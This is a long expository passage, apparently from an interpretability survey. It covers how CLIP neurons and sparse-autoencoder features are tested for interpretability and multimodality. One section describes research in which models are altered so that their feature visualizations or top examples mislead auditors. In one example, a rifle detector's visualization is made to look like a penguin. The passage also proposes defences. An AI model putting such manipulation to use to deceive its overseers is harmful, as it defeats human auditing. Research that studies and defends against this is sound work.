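People who understand what a neuron responds to should be able to predict which new images will activate it. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this with over 1,900 online workers. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron and nine that activated it least. These examples were either photographs or feature visualizations. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate the neuron more, so guessing would be right half the time.

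The study covered nine models, two of them CLIP models with different image encoders (a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B vision transformer). The researchers chose 84 neurons at random from each model and had 30 people judge each neuron. People were right about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs. Most differences between the models were not statistically significant, and none of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet (also called Inception v1). The CLIP models therefore showed no practical advantage over models trained on ImageNet, a much smaller collection of labelled photographs.

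This seems to conflict with Goh and colleagues' finding that most of the neurons they sampled from CLIP were interpretable. However, Goh and colleagues looked only at the last convolutional layer, while Zimmermann and colleagues sampled neurons from throughout each network. In both CLIP models, neurons in later layers were much easier to predict than those in earlier layers. This pattern was much weaker in networks of the same design trained only on ImageNet. The test photographs also came from ImageNet, whose categories are mostly objects and animals. ImageNet may contain few good examples for a neuron that responds to a politician or a written word, so the test could underestimate how well people would understand that neuron.

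The 80% figure came from the easiest version of the test, in which one of the two new photographs was among the most activating in the whole collection and the other was among the least. In tests of ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50, the researchers also used less extreme photographs, starting with ones from the 99th percentile of activations, which made the choice harder. Accuracy dropped sharply at this first step. With visualizations as examples, it fell almost to chance. The neurons that were easiest to predict in the first version were not reliably the easiest in the harder ones.

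The harder test may be unfair if a neuron does something different at lower activations. Zimmermann and colleagues expected similar behaviour throughout, because the activations form a single smooth distribution with no separate peak at the top. CLIP's Africa neuron weakens that argument, because it responds to flags at one strength and to people's appearance at another, even though CLIP's activations also thin out gradually from a peak near zero. Participants' failure on such a neuron is still informative, because the top examples don't describe what it usually does.

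Human tests are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 neurons would cost around $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). It uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people, and estimates the probability of a correct choice as

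p = σ( α [ (s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)) ] )

Here q⁺ and q⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating test images, E⁺ and E⁻ are the corresponding sets of examples, and s is the average similarity between an image and a set. The function σ converts the result to a probability, with zero becoming 50%, and α sets how far a given difference moves the probability from 50%. Suppose q⁺ has similarities of 0.6 to E⁺ and 0.3 to E⁻, and q⁻ has similarities of 0.4 and 0.5. The value in the outer brackets is 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4, so the program gives the right answer a probability above 50%. Averaging p over 20 such choices gives the neuron's Machine Interpretability Score.

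The scores correlated at 0.80 with the human results for individual neurons, close to the 0.82 that the researchers considered the maximum given the noise in the human data. The researchers also checked the scores' predictions in a new test with 236 people. The neurons in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 that the program rated easiest and hardest were also the easiest and hardest for people. The researchers then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 models and found that models that classified images more accurately tended to have lower scores.

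A test based on visual similarity could give a multimodal neuron a low score even if the neuron's label is easy to state. For example, a neuron might respond to both a photograph of a spider and the printed word "spider", which look very different. People can connect the two because they know the word. DreamSim might too, since it builds on CLIP-like models, but the correlation with people's choices on ImageNet photographs doesn't show whether it does.

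Other measures rank models differently by how easy they are to understand. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) calculates how clear and how polysemantic a neuron's examples look, and checks the results against user studies. It finds large differences between common models, with vision transformers and smaller, less accurate convolutional networks usually scoring worse. The result for convolutional networks is hard to reconcile with the 835-model study, which found lower scores for more accurate models. However, the two studies measure different things, since a set of examples can look clear without helping anyone predict the neuron's response to a new image.

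### Unreliable and manipulated visualizations

Feature visualizations did worse than photographs in all the models where Zimmermann and colleagues compared them. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) begins by showing that someone who can alter a network can make its visualizations show almost anything, such as the Mona Lisa, with little effect on how the network processes ordinary images. In one altered ResNet-50, all 512 units of a layer had nearly identical visualizations, but the network's accuracy did not change.

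Geirhos and colleagues also tested a normal Inception v1, which is more relevant to the original CLIP work because those researchers had no reason to deceive themselves. The test used visualizations of output neurons whose subjects were already known, such as cats, and ran them through the network. If a cat visualization shows what the network detects in cats, it should activate many of the same units as a cat photograph. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, its activations resembled those from cat photographs about as much as activations from unrelated photographs did. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

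Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what any method of this kind can guarantee. Suppose a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and someone knows only which image gives 1 and which gives 0. Guessing 0.5 for every other image is never wrong by more than 0.5. Without strong assumptions about the network, no other way of using those two images can guarantee a smaller error, because another network could have the same two extreme images and very different activations for other images.

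This result concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that visualizations are usually wrong. In the easy version of the prediction test, people who saw visualizations still did better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues consider visualizations useful for exploration but recommend against using them to confirm a hypothesis. They also advise combining them with dataset examples, as Olah and other developers of the method had already suggested. Goh and colleagues largely followed this advice.

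Deliberate manipulation is a greater concern for an outside auditor. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, altered a weapon detector built on CLIP ViT-L/14 so that the visualization of its assault-rifle feature looked like a penguin, although the feature detected rifles as well as before. As a defence, they propose looking at the photographs that most activate the feature. None of the top 100 showed a penguin, and about 91 of them had also been in the top 100 before the change. In a manipulated ResNet-50, about 72 of the top 100 stayed the same.

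Dataset examples can mislead an auditor too. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) showed that someone can manipulate a model to change either kind of example. A sample from every level of activation should be harder to fake, because it covers the neuron's ordinary responses as well as its extremes.

Clearer visualizations would not remove this problem. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) introduces a method called EnergyDPS and tests it on 100 learned features, which are directions that a separate network extracts from a model's activations. Four people and two AI models rated sets of images without being told which method had produced them. EnergyDPS got the highest ratings for how clearly the images shared a subject, ahead of two earlier methods. But these ratings measure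 clarity, and a set of images can clearly show penguins even if the feature responds to something else.

### Checks for a label

A label should state the range of activations to which it applies, and it should pass the following checks:

- **Precision.** Blind labelling finds the subject in most images throughout the stated range, including its weakest part. If the subject changes partway down, the neuron needs a second label.
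- **Recall.** New images of the subject, chosen without reference to their activations, also activate the neuron. They should include unusual views and drawings as well as typical photographs.
- **Near misses.** Related images that don't show the subject produce clearly weaker responses. For a label naming one politician, these would include other politicians at similar events.
- **Separate sources.** Dataset examples support any label based on a visualization. A mismatch between them calls for an explanation, especially if someone else trained the model.
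- **Agreement.** A second person who labels the same images independently reaches similar results.
- **Prediction.** People who know the label predict the neuron's response to new images better than people who don't.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, suggests measuring agreement between the people labeling images with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two people each mark 10% of the images as showing Trump and agree on 90% of all images. They would agree on 82% by chance, since (0.1 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, well below the value of 1 for perfect agreement.

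For prediction, the survey subtracts people's accuracy without the explanation from their accuracy with it. If people are right 80% of the time with the label and 65% without it, the label has added 15 percentage points. Comparing the 80% with the 50% expected from pure guessing would double the apparent gain to 30 points.

A neuron with a clear subject can still get a poor result if its label is bad. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* points out that tests of written explanations mix up the quality of the explanation with the interpretability of the unit it describes. The two-choice test helps separate them because it doesn't require a written label. If people can predict a neuron's responses from example images but not from its label, the label probably needs rewriting.

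## Choosing between single neurons and learned features

Rewriting a neuron's label only helps if the neuron responds to one subject. CLIP recognises some subjects that have no neuron of their own, and some of its neurons respond to several subjects. In these cases researchers often use learned features, which are directions (fixed combinations of neurons) found by a second network.

### Missing and conjoined subjects

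OpenAI's researchers looked for a San Francisco neuron in CLIP but failed to find one. The concept also did not seem to break down neatly into simpler units such as "California" and "city", and they suspected that CLIP represents it as a direction or some more complicated pattern.

Many other people also lack a neuron of their own in CLIP. Goh and colleagues found no neuron for the actress Jennifer Aniston, but one for her television series *Friends* responds to her. Similarly, the Donald Trump neuron helps represent Mike Pence. A search for a Pence neuron would find nothing, and studying the Trump neuron would show only part of how CLIP represents him.

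The opposite problem is a neuron that responds to too many subjects. Goh and colleagues noticed that the subjects of CLIP's polysemantic neurons are often suspiciously linked. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which begin with the same four letters. Another responds to actors and velociraptors. The researchers called such subjects "conjoined" because they overlap superficially in one respect, such as spelling, but otherwise differ.

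Goh and colleagues offered possible reasons. The neuron may be left over from early training, when the model could not yet tell the words apart. The words may also still be hard to distinguish in some images, such as those with very large letters. Sharing a neuron may also save space. They did not rule out coincidence, since each subject has so many aspects that some will overlap by chance.

### How concepts can share neurons

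The superposition hypothesis holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space, so that concepts share neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three concepts. It could use these activations, which point in directions 120 degrees apart:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | 0.5 | 0.87 |
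| Bridge | −1 | 0 |
| X-ray | 0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 is polysemantic because it has the same activation for spiders and X-rays. But a later layer can still tell them apart by taking the dot product of the two neurons' activations with each concept's direction. For a picture of a spider, this gives 1 for "spider" and −0.5 for each of the other concepts, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero.

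The scheme breaks down when many concepts appear together. A picture with a spider and an X-ray has activations of 1 and 0, which give only 0.5 for each concept. If all three are present, the activations cancel out completely. *what are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, compares this kind of interference to crossed wires and notes that weak concepts can get lost in it.

Real layers have room for many more concepts. Two random directions in a space of 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±0.03, so thousands of concepts can share the space with little interference as long as few are active at once. If CLIP works this way, a direction is often the right unit to study. But there are infinitely many directions, and most of them are meaningless.

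### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions by learning to rebuild a layer's activations from a few parts. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, trained them on CLIP ViT-L/14 as follows:

1. Run the ImageNet photographs through CLIP and save the vector v that one layer holds for each, usually at the class token.
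2. Subtract a learned offset b from v and multiply the result by a matrix. Keep the largest positive values and set the rest to zero. Each value is the activation of one learned feature.
3. Multiply each feature's activation by that feature's direction, add up the results, and add b back. This gives a reconstruction v̂.
4. Adjust the matrix, the directions and the offset to make v̂ closer to v, and repeat with more images.

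The list of directions is called a dictionary. It can have as many entries as v or many times more. Pach and colleagues tried up to 64 times as many, which gives 65,536 features for a vector of 1,024 numbers.

The simplest version keeps all positive values in step 2 and uses a penalty to make most of them zero. It minimizes

|v − v̂|² + λ Σₖ aₖ

where aₖ is the activation of feature k. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second charges λ for every unit of activation. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1, since otherwise the network could avoid the charge by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

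The penalty also distorts the activations. If v contains a feature with strength x that doesn't overlap with any other, the loss is lowest when the feature's activation is x − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 2 gets an activation of 1.8, and one of strength 0.1 gets an activation of zero.

Pach and colleagues instead limited the number of active features directly, to an average of K = 20 per image. In their preferred "Matryoshka" version, about the first 6% of the dictionary and two larger portions must also each reconstruct v on their own. This encourages the early features to cover broad subjects and the later ones details.

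A small K makes each image easier to explain but loses more information. The reconstructions captured 31% of the variance in the activations with K = 1, 67% with K = 20, and 75% with K = 50.

The right number also depends on the position in the image. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) found that image patches typically activated 300 to 700 features each in dictionaries for the smaller CLIP ViT-B/32. Comparable dictionaries for the language model GPT-2 used 20 to 50 per word or word fragment. A person can read through 20 features, but not several hundred for every patch.

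### Measuring whether a feature has one subject

To compare learned features with neurons, Pach and colleagues introduced a monosemanticity score. It is high if the images that activate a unit look alike to DINOv2, a separate vision model. They rescale the unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and then calculate

MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ

Here aₙ and aₘ are the rescaled activations for two images, sₙₘ is the cosine similarity of the images' DINOv2 vectors, and the sums cover all pairs of different images. Pach and colleagues describe the score as a weighted average like this one, but their printed formula divides by the number of pairs, which could not produce the scores near 1 that they report.

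Suppose three images have activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.1. The first two show spiders and have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, while the third has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. The weights of the three pairs are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.08, so the score is 0.738/0.98, or about 0.75. If all three activations were equal, the score would be about 0.37.

In a test of the score against human judgment, 71 online workers answered 1,000 questions. For each question, they saw the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two units and chose the set that looked more focused on one thing. The majority of three answers agreed with the score 56% of the time when the two units' scores were within 0.1 of each other, and more than 90% of the time when they differed by at least 0.8.

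Learned features scored far higher than what Pach and colleagues call neurons. In CLIP's last layer, the best neuron scored 0.01, while the best feature in a Matryoshka dictionary of the same size scored 0.82. About 90% of that dictionary's features scored higher than the original neurons. However, the average feature scored only 0.16, or 0.23 in a dictionary four times as large.

The gap in scores probably exaggerates how much neurons and features differ. A learned feature is exactly zero for most images, so those images have no weight in the score. A neuron in this study has some value for every image, and after rescaling, that value is probably well above zero for typical images. Almost every pair of images then counts, and the score approaches the average similarity of two random photographs, regardless of which images activate the neuron most strongly. This would explain why the neurons'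 scores in the last layer were nearly identical, with a mean of 0.0135 and a standard deviation of 0.0002. When similarity was measured with a CLIP model instead of DINOv2, the neurons averaged 0.48 and the features about 0.6.

These neurons are also a different kind of unit from the Spider-Man neuron. Each is a single number in the vector that a vision transformer passes from layer to layer, or in its final output. Goh and colleagues studied convolutional units followed by a ReLU, which acts on each unit separately and so makes concepts more likely to align with individual units. No such function is applied to the vector passed between a transformer's layers. Pach and colleagues' results are good evidence against interpreting these transformer neurons individually, but they do not show that learned features are better than the neurons in RN50-x4.

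### Changing the answer with one feature

A feature is more useful if changing it has a predictable effect. Pach and colleagues inserted a dictionary between the image encoder and the language model in LLaVA-1.5, set one feature to a chosen value at every image position, and passed the reconstruction to the language model. They gave LLaVA a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the value of a feature that responds to pencils, the poem included more pencil imagery until it was only about pencils. When they set a knife feature to negative values, LLaVA first mistook the knives in a photograph for wooden utensils and then left them out, but it still described the strawberries.

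They also tested 1,000 features by asking for a one-word description of the white image and using CLIP to measure how well the word matched the images that most activate each feature. Raising the feature increased the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. ImageNet photographs had an average similarity of 0.283 to their own class names and 0.185 to random ones, so the increase was about half the gap between a random match and a correct one.

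Joseph and colleagues measured the effect on CLIP's own answers, using zero-shot classification with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. For each image, they recorded the probability p(w) of every word, set one feature to a very high value at all positions, and recorded the new probability p′(w). The feature's steerability is

S = average over images of Σ_w [p′(w) − p(w)]²

If the original probabilities are small and the change spreads all the probability equally over n words, S is about n × (1/n)², or 1/n. A feature that makes CLIP predict "dragon" for every image scores about 1, and one that splits the probability evenly among ten words scores about 0.1. Joseph and colleagues counted a feature as steerable if it scored above 0.1.

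By this standard, 10–15% of the features in the deeper layers were steerable, as was a similar share of the neurons, meaning single numbers in the transformer's vector. The counts differ because the dictionary has 49,152 features and the vector has only 768 neurons. In a sample of 12,000 features from the last layer, 1,322 were steerable, which suggests about 5,400 in the whole dictionary. At 10–15%, only about 75 to 115 neurons would be steerable.

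Joseph and colleagues also compared how much of the vocabulary features and neurons could reach. A 25% sample of the features (some 12,000 units) reached about 550 words, while a 25% sample of the neurons (only 192 units) reached about 50. The features reached about 11 times as many words with over 60 times as many units, which implies that many of the features were redundant or had little effect.

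The score also treats ten unrelated words the same as ten related ones, and a feature can score badly because the vocabulary lacks the right word. Setting a feature very high may also push CLIP into a state that no real image produces. An effect under those conditions shows that the feature can change the answer, but not that CLIP normally relies on it.

### Objections to learned features

Removing features tests that reliance more directly. Joseph and colleagues had CLIP classify celebrity photographs as male or female, a task in which blond hair misleads it. They found the features that were more active for blond people and set those features to zero. In the best layers, accuracy on the worst-performing combination of gender and hair colour rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. Removing neurons chosen the same way raised it to at most 78.9%, and removing random features did not help.

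This is only modest evidence that CLIP uses the features. The percentages are consistent with a group of 180 photographs, so the improvement would be six photographs. The gap was wider when the researchers accepted a loss of up to 4% in the other groups. Removing features then reached 86.7%, compared with 80.6% for removing neurons.

A feature that is easy to label may still be a poor way to control the model. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) scored all 65,536 features of a CLIP dictionary on how well a CLIP-Dissect label fitted them and how well they steered LLaVA towards that label. Only 19% were above average on both. The two scores were almost unrelated. Of the features with above-average labels, 49% also steered well, compared with 41% of the rest.

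Kulkarni and colleagues searched the same dictionary for features matching two lists of ImageNet-related concepts that a user might want. They found none for 27% of the concepts on one list and 45% on the other, although they had trained the dictionary on ImageNet. CLIP-Dissect gives each feature only its best label, so some of the unmatched concepts may have features that were labeled with a near-synonym. To add missing concepts, the researchers removed the least useful features and trained new ones for concepts chosen in advance, which improved the labels and the steering.

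Reconstruction also loses information, though the lost part may matter less to CLIP than its size suggests. In one of Joseph and colleagues' dictionaries for a middle layer, the reconstruction missed 23% of the variance in one component's output, but substituting it for the original removed only 5% of that output's contribution to CLIP's accuracy, as measured by cross-entropy. The 5% loss is an average, so the missing part could still include a rare association that an auditor is looking for.

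Two dictionaries trained on the same activations may also contain different features, because training starts from random values. An auditor can train several dictionaries and trust only the features that recur, but this takes more compute.

A dictionary may also stop working when someone retrains the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary on CLIP's final image vectors, where it left 22% of the variance unexplained. After ordinary further training of CLIP on ImageNet, the dictionary's errors were larger than the variance of the vectors, and only 19% of the original features were still in use. Penalizing the model for activating new features during training kept it accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images, but Morelli and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler penalty on any change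 to the vectors achieved most of this benefit.

### When a single neuron is enough

Goh and colleagues found CLIP's neurons easier to interpret than random directions, so they are a good place to start. A single neuron is enough if it passes the checks for a label and the question is about that neuron, such as whether the Trump neuron also responds to his associates. Studying it requires no second network and introduces no reconstruction error. Anyone who downloads the same model can examine neuron 244, but checking a learned feature also requires the dictionary.

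Learned features work better than single neurons when a neuron responds to several subjects, when the evidence is spread over many neurons, or when the model is a vision transformer and the researcher wants to study its running vector. They can also reveal subjects nobody thought to look for. For a subject chosen in advance, such as San Francisco, a linear probe trained on labelled photographs may be simpler, since a dictionary may not contain a matching feature. A probe can show that the information is present, but testing whether CLIP uses it requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the answer.

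## Testing whether one unit serves both pictures and words

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on captions as well as images because CLIP's two encoders produce vectors of the same length. They can then test whether one learned feature responds both to a photograph of a spider and to the caption "a spider". Goh and colleagues could not test this with neuron 244 because that neuron receives only images.

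The word "multimodal" now covers three claims, which need different tests:

| Claim | Where the unit is | What a test compares |
|---|---|---|
| One unit responds to photographs and rendered text | CLIP's image encoder | The unit's activations for photographs and for pictures of words |
| One direction serves image vectors and caption vectors | The space where the two encoders' outputs meet | A learned feature's activations for images and for captions |
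| One unit serves pictures and words in a language model | A layer that processes both image patches and text | The unit's activations for patches and for text, and its effect on the output |

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. An image encoder could learn to read "spider" even if image vectors and caption vectors shared no direction for spiders, and the vectors could share one even if the encoder couldn't read at all. A language model that accepts pictures has its own additional layers and units, so a result about CLIP's units is only weak evidence about them.

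### Photographs and rendered words

Testing whether a neuron in the image encoder responds to both pictures and words requires photographs of the subject and images of its name on a plain background. The photographs should contain no writing. A comic-book cover, for example, often includes the hero's name, so a neuron that responds only to text could seem to respond to the hero's appearance too.

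The test words need controls because some CLIP neurons respond to spelling. "Spicier" is spelled more like "spider" than "web" is, but it has nothing to do with spiders. A neuron for the topic of spiders should therefore respond more to "web", and one that responds more to "spicier" is probably detecting letters.

This claim is the best supported of the three, although Goh and colleagues did not count how many neurons respond to both photographs and rendered text.

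### One feature for images and captions

The image and text encoders share no neurons, so a search for a shared unit has to use their output vectors. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on these vectors from CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They used 600,000 vectors from COCO, a collection of photographs with several captions each.

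To find out which kind of input a feature serves, they calculated its modality score:

M = a_image / (a_image + a_text)

Here a_image is the feature's average activation over all images, and a_text is its average over all captions. If the averages are 0.60 and 0.02, the score is 0.60/0.62, or about 0.97. A score near 1 means the feature responds almost only to images, and a score near 0 means it responds almost only to captions.

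A score of 0.5 means that the two averages are equal, but the feature may still respond to unrelated subjects, such as dogs in photographs and trains in captions. A score of 0.97 doesn't rule out strong responses to some captions, since an average of 0.02 could come from an activation of 0.5 on 4% of captions.

In all four models, most features scored near 0 or near 1, though some scored around 0.5. Papadimitriou and colleagues measured how much each feature is used by taking its average activation, which they call its energy. Features that respond to only one kind of input had almost all of the energy, so those scoring around 0.5 were little used.

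CLIP can still match images with captions, because two features can point in similar directions without being the same. The researchers measured this with a bridge score for each pair of features:

B(i, j) = average(xᵢ · yⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the activation of feature i for an image, yⱼ is the activation of feature j for the image's caption, and dᵢ and dⱼ are the features' directions. The average is over all matching pairs of images and captions. Suppose an image feature for surfboards has an activation of 0.5 for one image in ten, and a text feature has an activation of 0.4 for the captions of those images. The average product is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, the bridge score is 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012.

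The bridge scores of all feature pairs add up to the average dot product between the reconstructed image vectors and the reconstructed vectors of their captions, ignoring any offset. Each score therefore shows how much a pair contributes to the agreement between the encoders. In CLIP, a text feature for bananas scored highly with image features for bananas on a table, in someone's hand or cut up.

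The score doesn't correct for how common the features are. Two features that are active for nearly every image and caption can score high even though they raise the similarity of mismatched pairs just as much. A high score is therefore better evidence of a shared subject when both features are selective.

### Which features come back in a second run

To measure how much dictionaries vary between runs, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five of them, each with 4,096 features, on the same SigLIP2 vectors. For every two dictionaries, they matched each feature in one with a feature in the other so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible. This average, which they call stability, was only 0.16.

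With only the 512 highest-energy features in each dictionary, the stability was 0.92. These features accounted for about 99% of the total activation. If these 512 features kept the same matches in the full dictionaries, the other 3,584 would have an average similarity of only about 0.05, no higher than that of unrelated directions.

The common features have subjects such as "red" or "two women". Some of the rare ones also make sense, including features for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts, but they may not appear in another dictionary. An auditor who trusts only recurring features would discard many of these rare features. The figures are for SigLIP2 only, so an auditor of CLIP would have to repeat the test.

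The researchers also varied the training data from five images per caption to five captions per image. More images produced more image features, and more captions produced more text features, but the features with the most energy seemed to stay much the same. The split between images and captions therefore probably doesn't come only from an unbalanced training set, although the evidence is a visual comparison of maps of the features.

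### Does the autoencoder cause the split?

Image vectors and caption vectors occupy different regions of the shared space. Two unrelated images usually have more similar vectors than an image and a caption do. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore tested whether their features simply point from one region to the other, by using each feature's direction to classify vectors as images or captions. Many of the most active features classified them almost perfectly. But many others, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, were hardly better than chance, even though most features respond to only one kind of input.

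They explain this by the autoencoder setting all but the largest values to zero. Suppose a feature's value is kept only if it exceeds 0.29. If a photograph gives it a value of 0.30 and the matching caption gives it 0.28, its activation is 0.30 for the photograph and zero for the caption. If captions usually fall just below the threshold while their images exceed it, the modality score will be close to 1, even though the feature's direction aligns only slightly better with images than with captions.

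Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that better training can correct much of the split. They prove that if every image vector has a positive dot product with its caption's vector, a fully split dictionary can be turned into one in which each image shares a feature with its caption.

The proof splits a text direction into two parts. Suppose an image feature has the direction (1, 0) and a text feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The text direction is 0.6 times the image direction plus 0.8 times a new direction, (0, 1). A caption can therefore activate the image feature at 0.6 and a new feature at 0.8.

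This guarantee is weak because the construction may need a new direction for every image–caption pair, which could mean millions of directions. The caption in the example also still needs a direction that the image doesn't use. The theorem shows that an image and its caption can share a feature, but not that they represent the concept in the same direction.

The practical method adds a penalty during training:

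λ Σₖ √(xₖ² + yₖ²)

where xₖ and yₖ are feature k's activations for an image and its caption. If the image and the caption each activate a different feature with strength 1, the sum is 2. If they both activate the same feature, it is √2, or about 1.41, so sharing is cheaper. The full version also hides the same random features from both inputs at each training step. For CLIP, it hides each feature with a probability of 20%.

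Kaushik and colleagues tested how much of CLIP's ability to match images with words the features preserve. Using CLIP ViT-B/16, they classified images by comparing the feature activations of images and class descriptions instead of CLIP's original vectors. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, accuracy was 65.7% with a standard dictionary, 84.2% with their grouped version and 91.6% with the original vectors. On ImageNet, the grouped version raised accuracy only from 30.3% to 37.3%, compared with 68.6% for the original vectors. Part of the gain may come from the grouped version's separate offsets for images and captions, which the standard version lacks.

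Their counts also show how much the size of the split depends on the definition. In a standard dictionary trained on CLIP vectors from COCO, 5,364 of 8,192 features (65%) were active for at least one image and at least one caption in a test set of 10,000 pairs. Their method raised the number to 6,909 (84%). A feature with a modality score of 0.97 can easily pass this looser test, so these counts don't contradict Papadimitriou and colleagues.

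A stricter measure from the same paper tests whether the images and captions that activate a feature are about the same thing. It uses a second model to compare every activating image with every activating caption, and gives more weight to pairs with strong activations. A feature that activated on photographs of dogs and captions about trains would score low. The grouped dictionaries scored higher than standard ones on this measure too.

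The difference matters when someone uses the text encoder to label image features. Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect blond hair in celebrity photographs, named each feature after the word or phrase with the most similar caption vector, and listed the features that contributed most to the probe's output. With their dictionary, the list included "blond girl" and "blonde woman", which suggests that the probe also relied on gender. The names from the standard dictionary were much less useful. This method can give a clear image feature a poor name if captions represent its subject in a different direction.

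The same method worked on a music-trained version of CLAP, a counterpart of CLIP that matches sound with text. Accuracy at naming a genre rose from 37.6% with a standard dictionary to 70.5% with the grouping penalty, almost the same as CLAP's own 71.0%. In another test, the researchers searched for music with the phrase "A peaceful song" and raised a "violin" feature in the phrase's activations. The top result changed from a piece without a violin to one with a violin in the background, then to one with violin as the main instrument. This is only one example, but it shows that a feature found in text can change which sound the model selects.

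### Do image and text directions really differ?

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue that the split reflects a real difference in the vectors. They trained one dictionary on image vectors and another on caption vectors, so neither could influence the other's directions. They then looked for pairs of features whose activations were correlated across matching images and captions. Unlike the bridge score, a correlation does not rise just because both features are common.

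In tests of CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2 using COCO, pairs of image and text features with higher correlations tended to point in more similar directions, but even pairs with correlations of at least 0.8 usually did not point in the same direction. The larger versions of the four models showed the same pattern. In CLIP, an image feature and a text feature for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine similarity of 0.58, or an angle of about 55 degrees. For a pair about policemen, the cosine similarity was 0.50.

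Some of this difference could come from training two dictionaries. As a rough baseline, common features in the SigLIP2 stability test reappeared with an average similarity of 0.92, and the baseball pair is well below that. The comparison means little for rare features, which often fail to reappear even when both dictionaries learn from the same vectors.

If the directions differ, one shared feature cannot represent both perfectly. Lee and colleagues calculate the cost of replacing two directions with the one halfway between them. If the cosine similarity of the original directions is ρ, the share of the squared strength lost on each side is

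(1 − ρ) / 2

For the baseball pair, the loss is (1 − 0.58)/2, or 21%. An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct its input will avoid this loss by using two features if it has enough capacity.

Their alternative is to keep the separate dictionaries and pair up the features afterwards by their correlations. They compared this with shared dictionaries on CLIP ViT-B/32, giving each method the same number of parameters:

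| Dictionary | Reconstruction error on COCO | Right caption ranked first | Right image ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, standard | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared, with grouping penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate, before pairing | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate, after pairing | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

The grouping penalty raised the reconstruction error by about 17%. The theory predicts such an increase if the directions differ. Pairing the features afterwards avoided the increase and gave much better retrieval, although the grouping penalty did slightly better on ImageNet. The advantage in retrieval was largest when few features could be active at once, and it shrank when the limit rose to 64.

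Lee and colleagues also prove that if the vectors for an image and its matching caption point in different directions, at least one concept must have a different direction in images than in text. This proof is less persuasive than their measurements because it assumes that an image and its caption contain exactly the same concepts in the same strengths. A photograph usually shows many things its caption leaves out, which would make the vectors differ even if every concept had a single direction.

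The autoencoder exaggerates the split between images and text, since a different training method makes many more features respond to both. But the separate dictionaries and the higher reconstruction error are good evidence that the image and text directions for a concept often differ. A single direction therefore doesn't always serve both, but the two directions are related, since their similarity of 0.58 is far above the value near zero expected for unrelated directions. CLIP's contrastive training requires only this overlap.

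### Pictures and words inside language models

In a language model that accepts pictures, image patches and words pass through the same layers, so a single neuron can respond to both. This is impossible in CLIP because it processes images and text in separate encoders.

In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, to an image encoder trained on images without captions. They trained only a linear layer between the two, using image–caption pairs, and kept both networks fixed. The linear layer's output did not yet correspond to words that described the image; that translation happened deeper inside GPT-J.

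The researchers looked for neurons that were active for an image and raised the probability of a word describing it. When they removed these neurons' contributions, GPT-J's captions changed more than when they removed those of random neurons from the same layers. This is strong evidence that neurons formed by training on text alone can take part in describing pictures. However, the criteria require a neuron to promote the word in the output, but not to respond to that word in the input.

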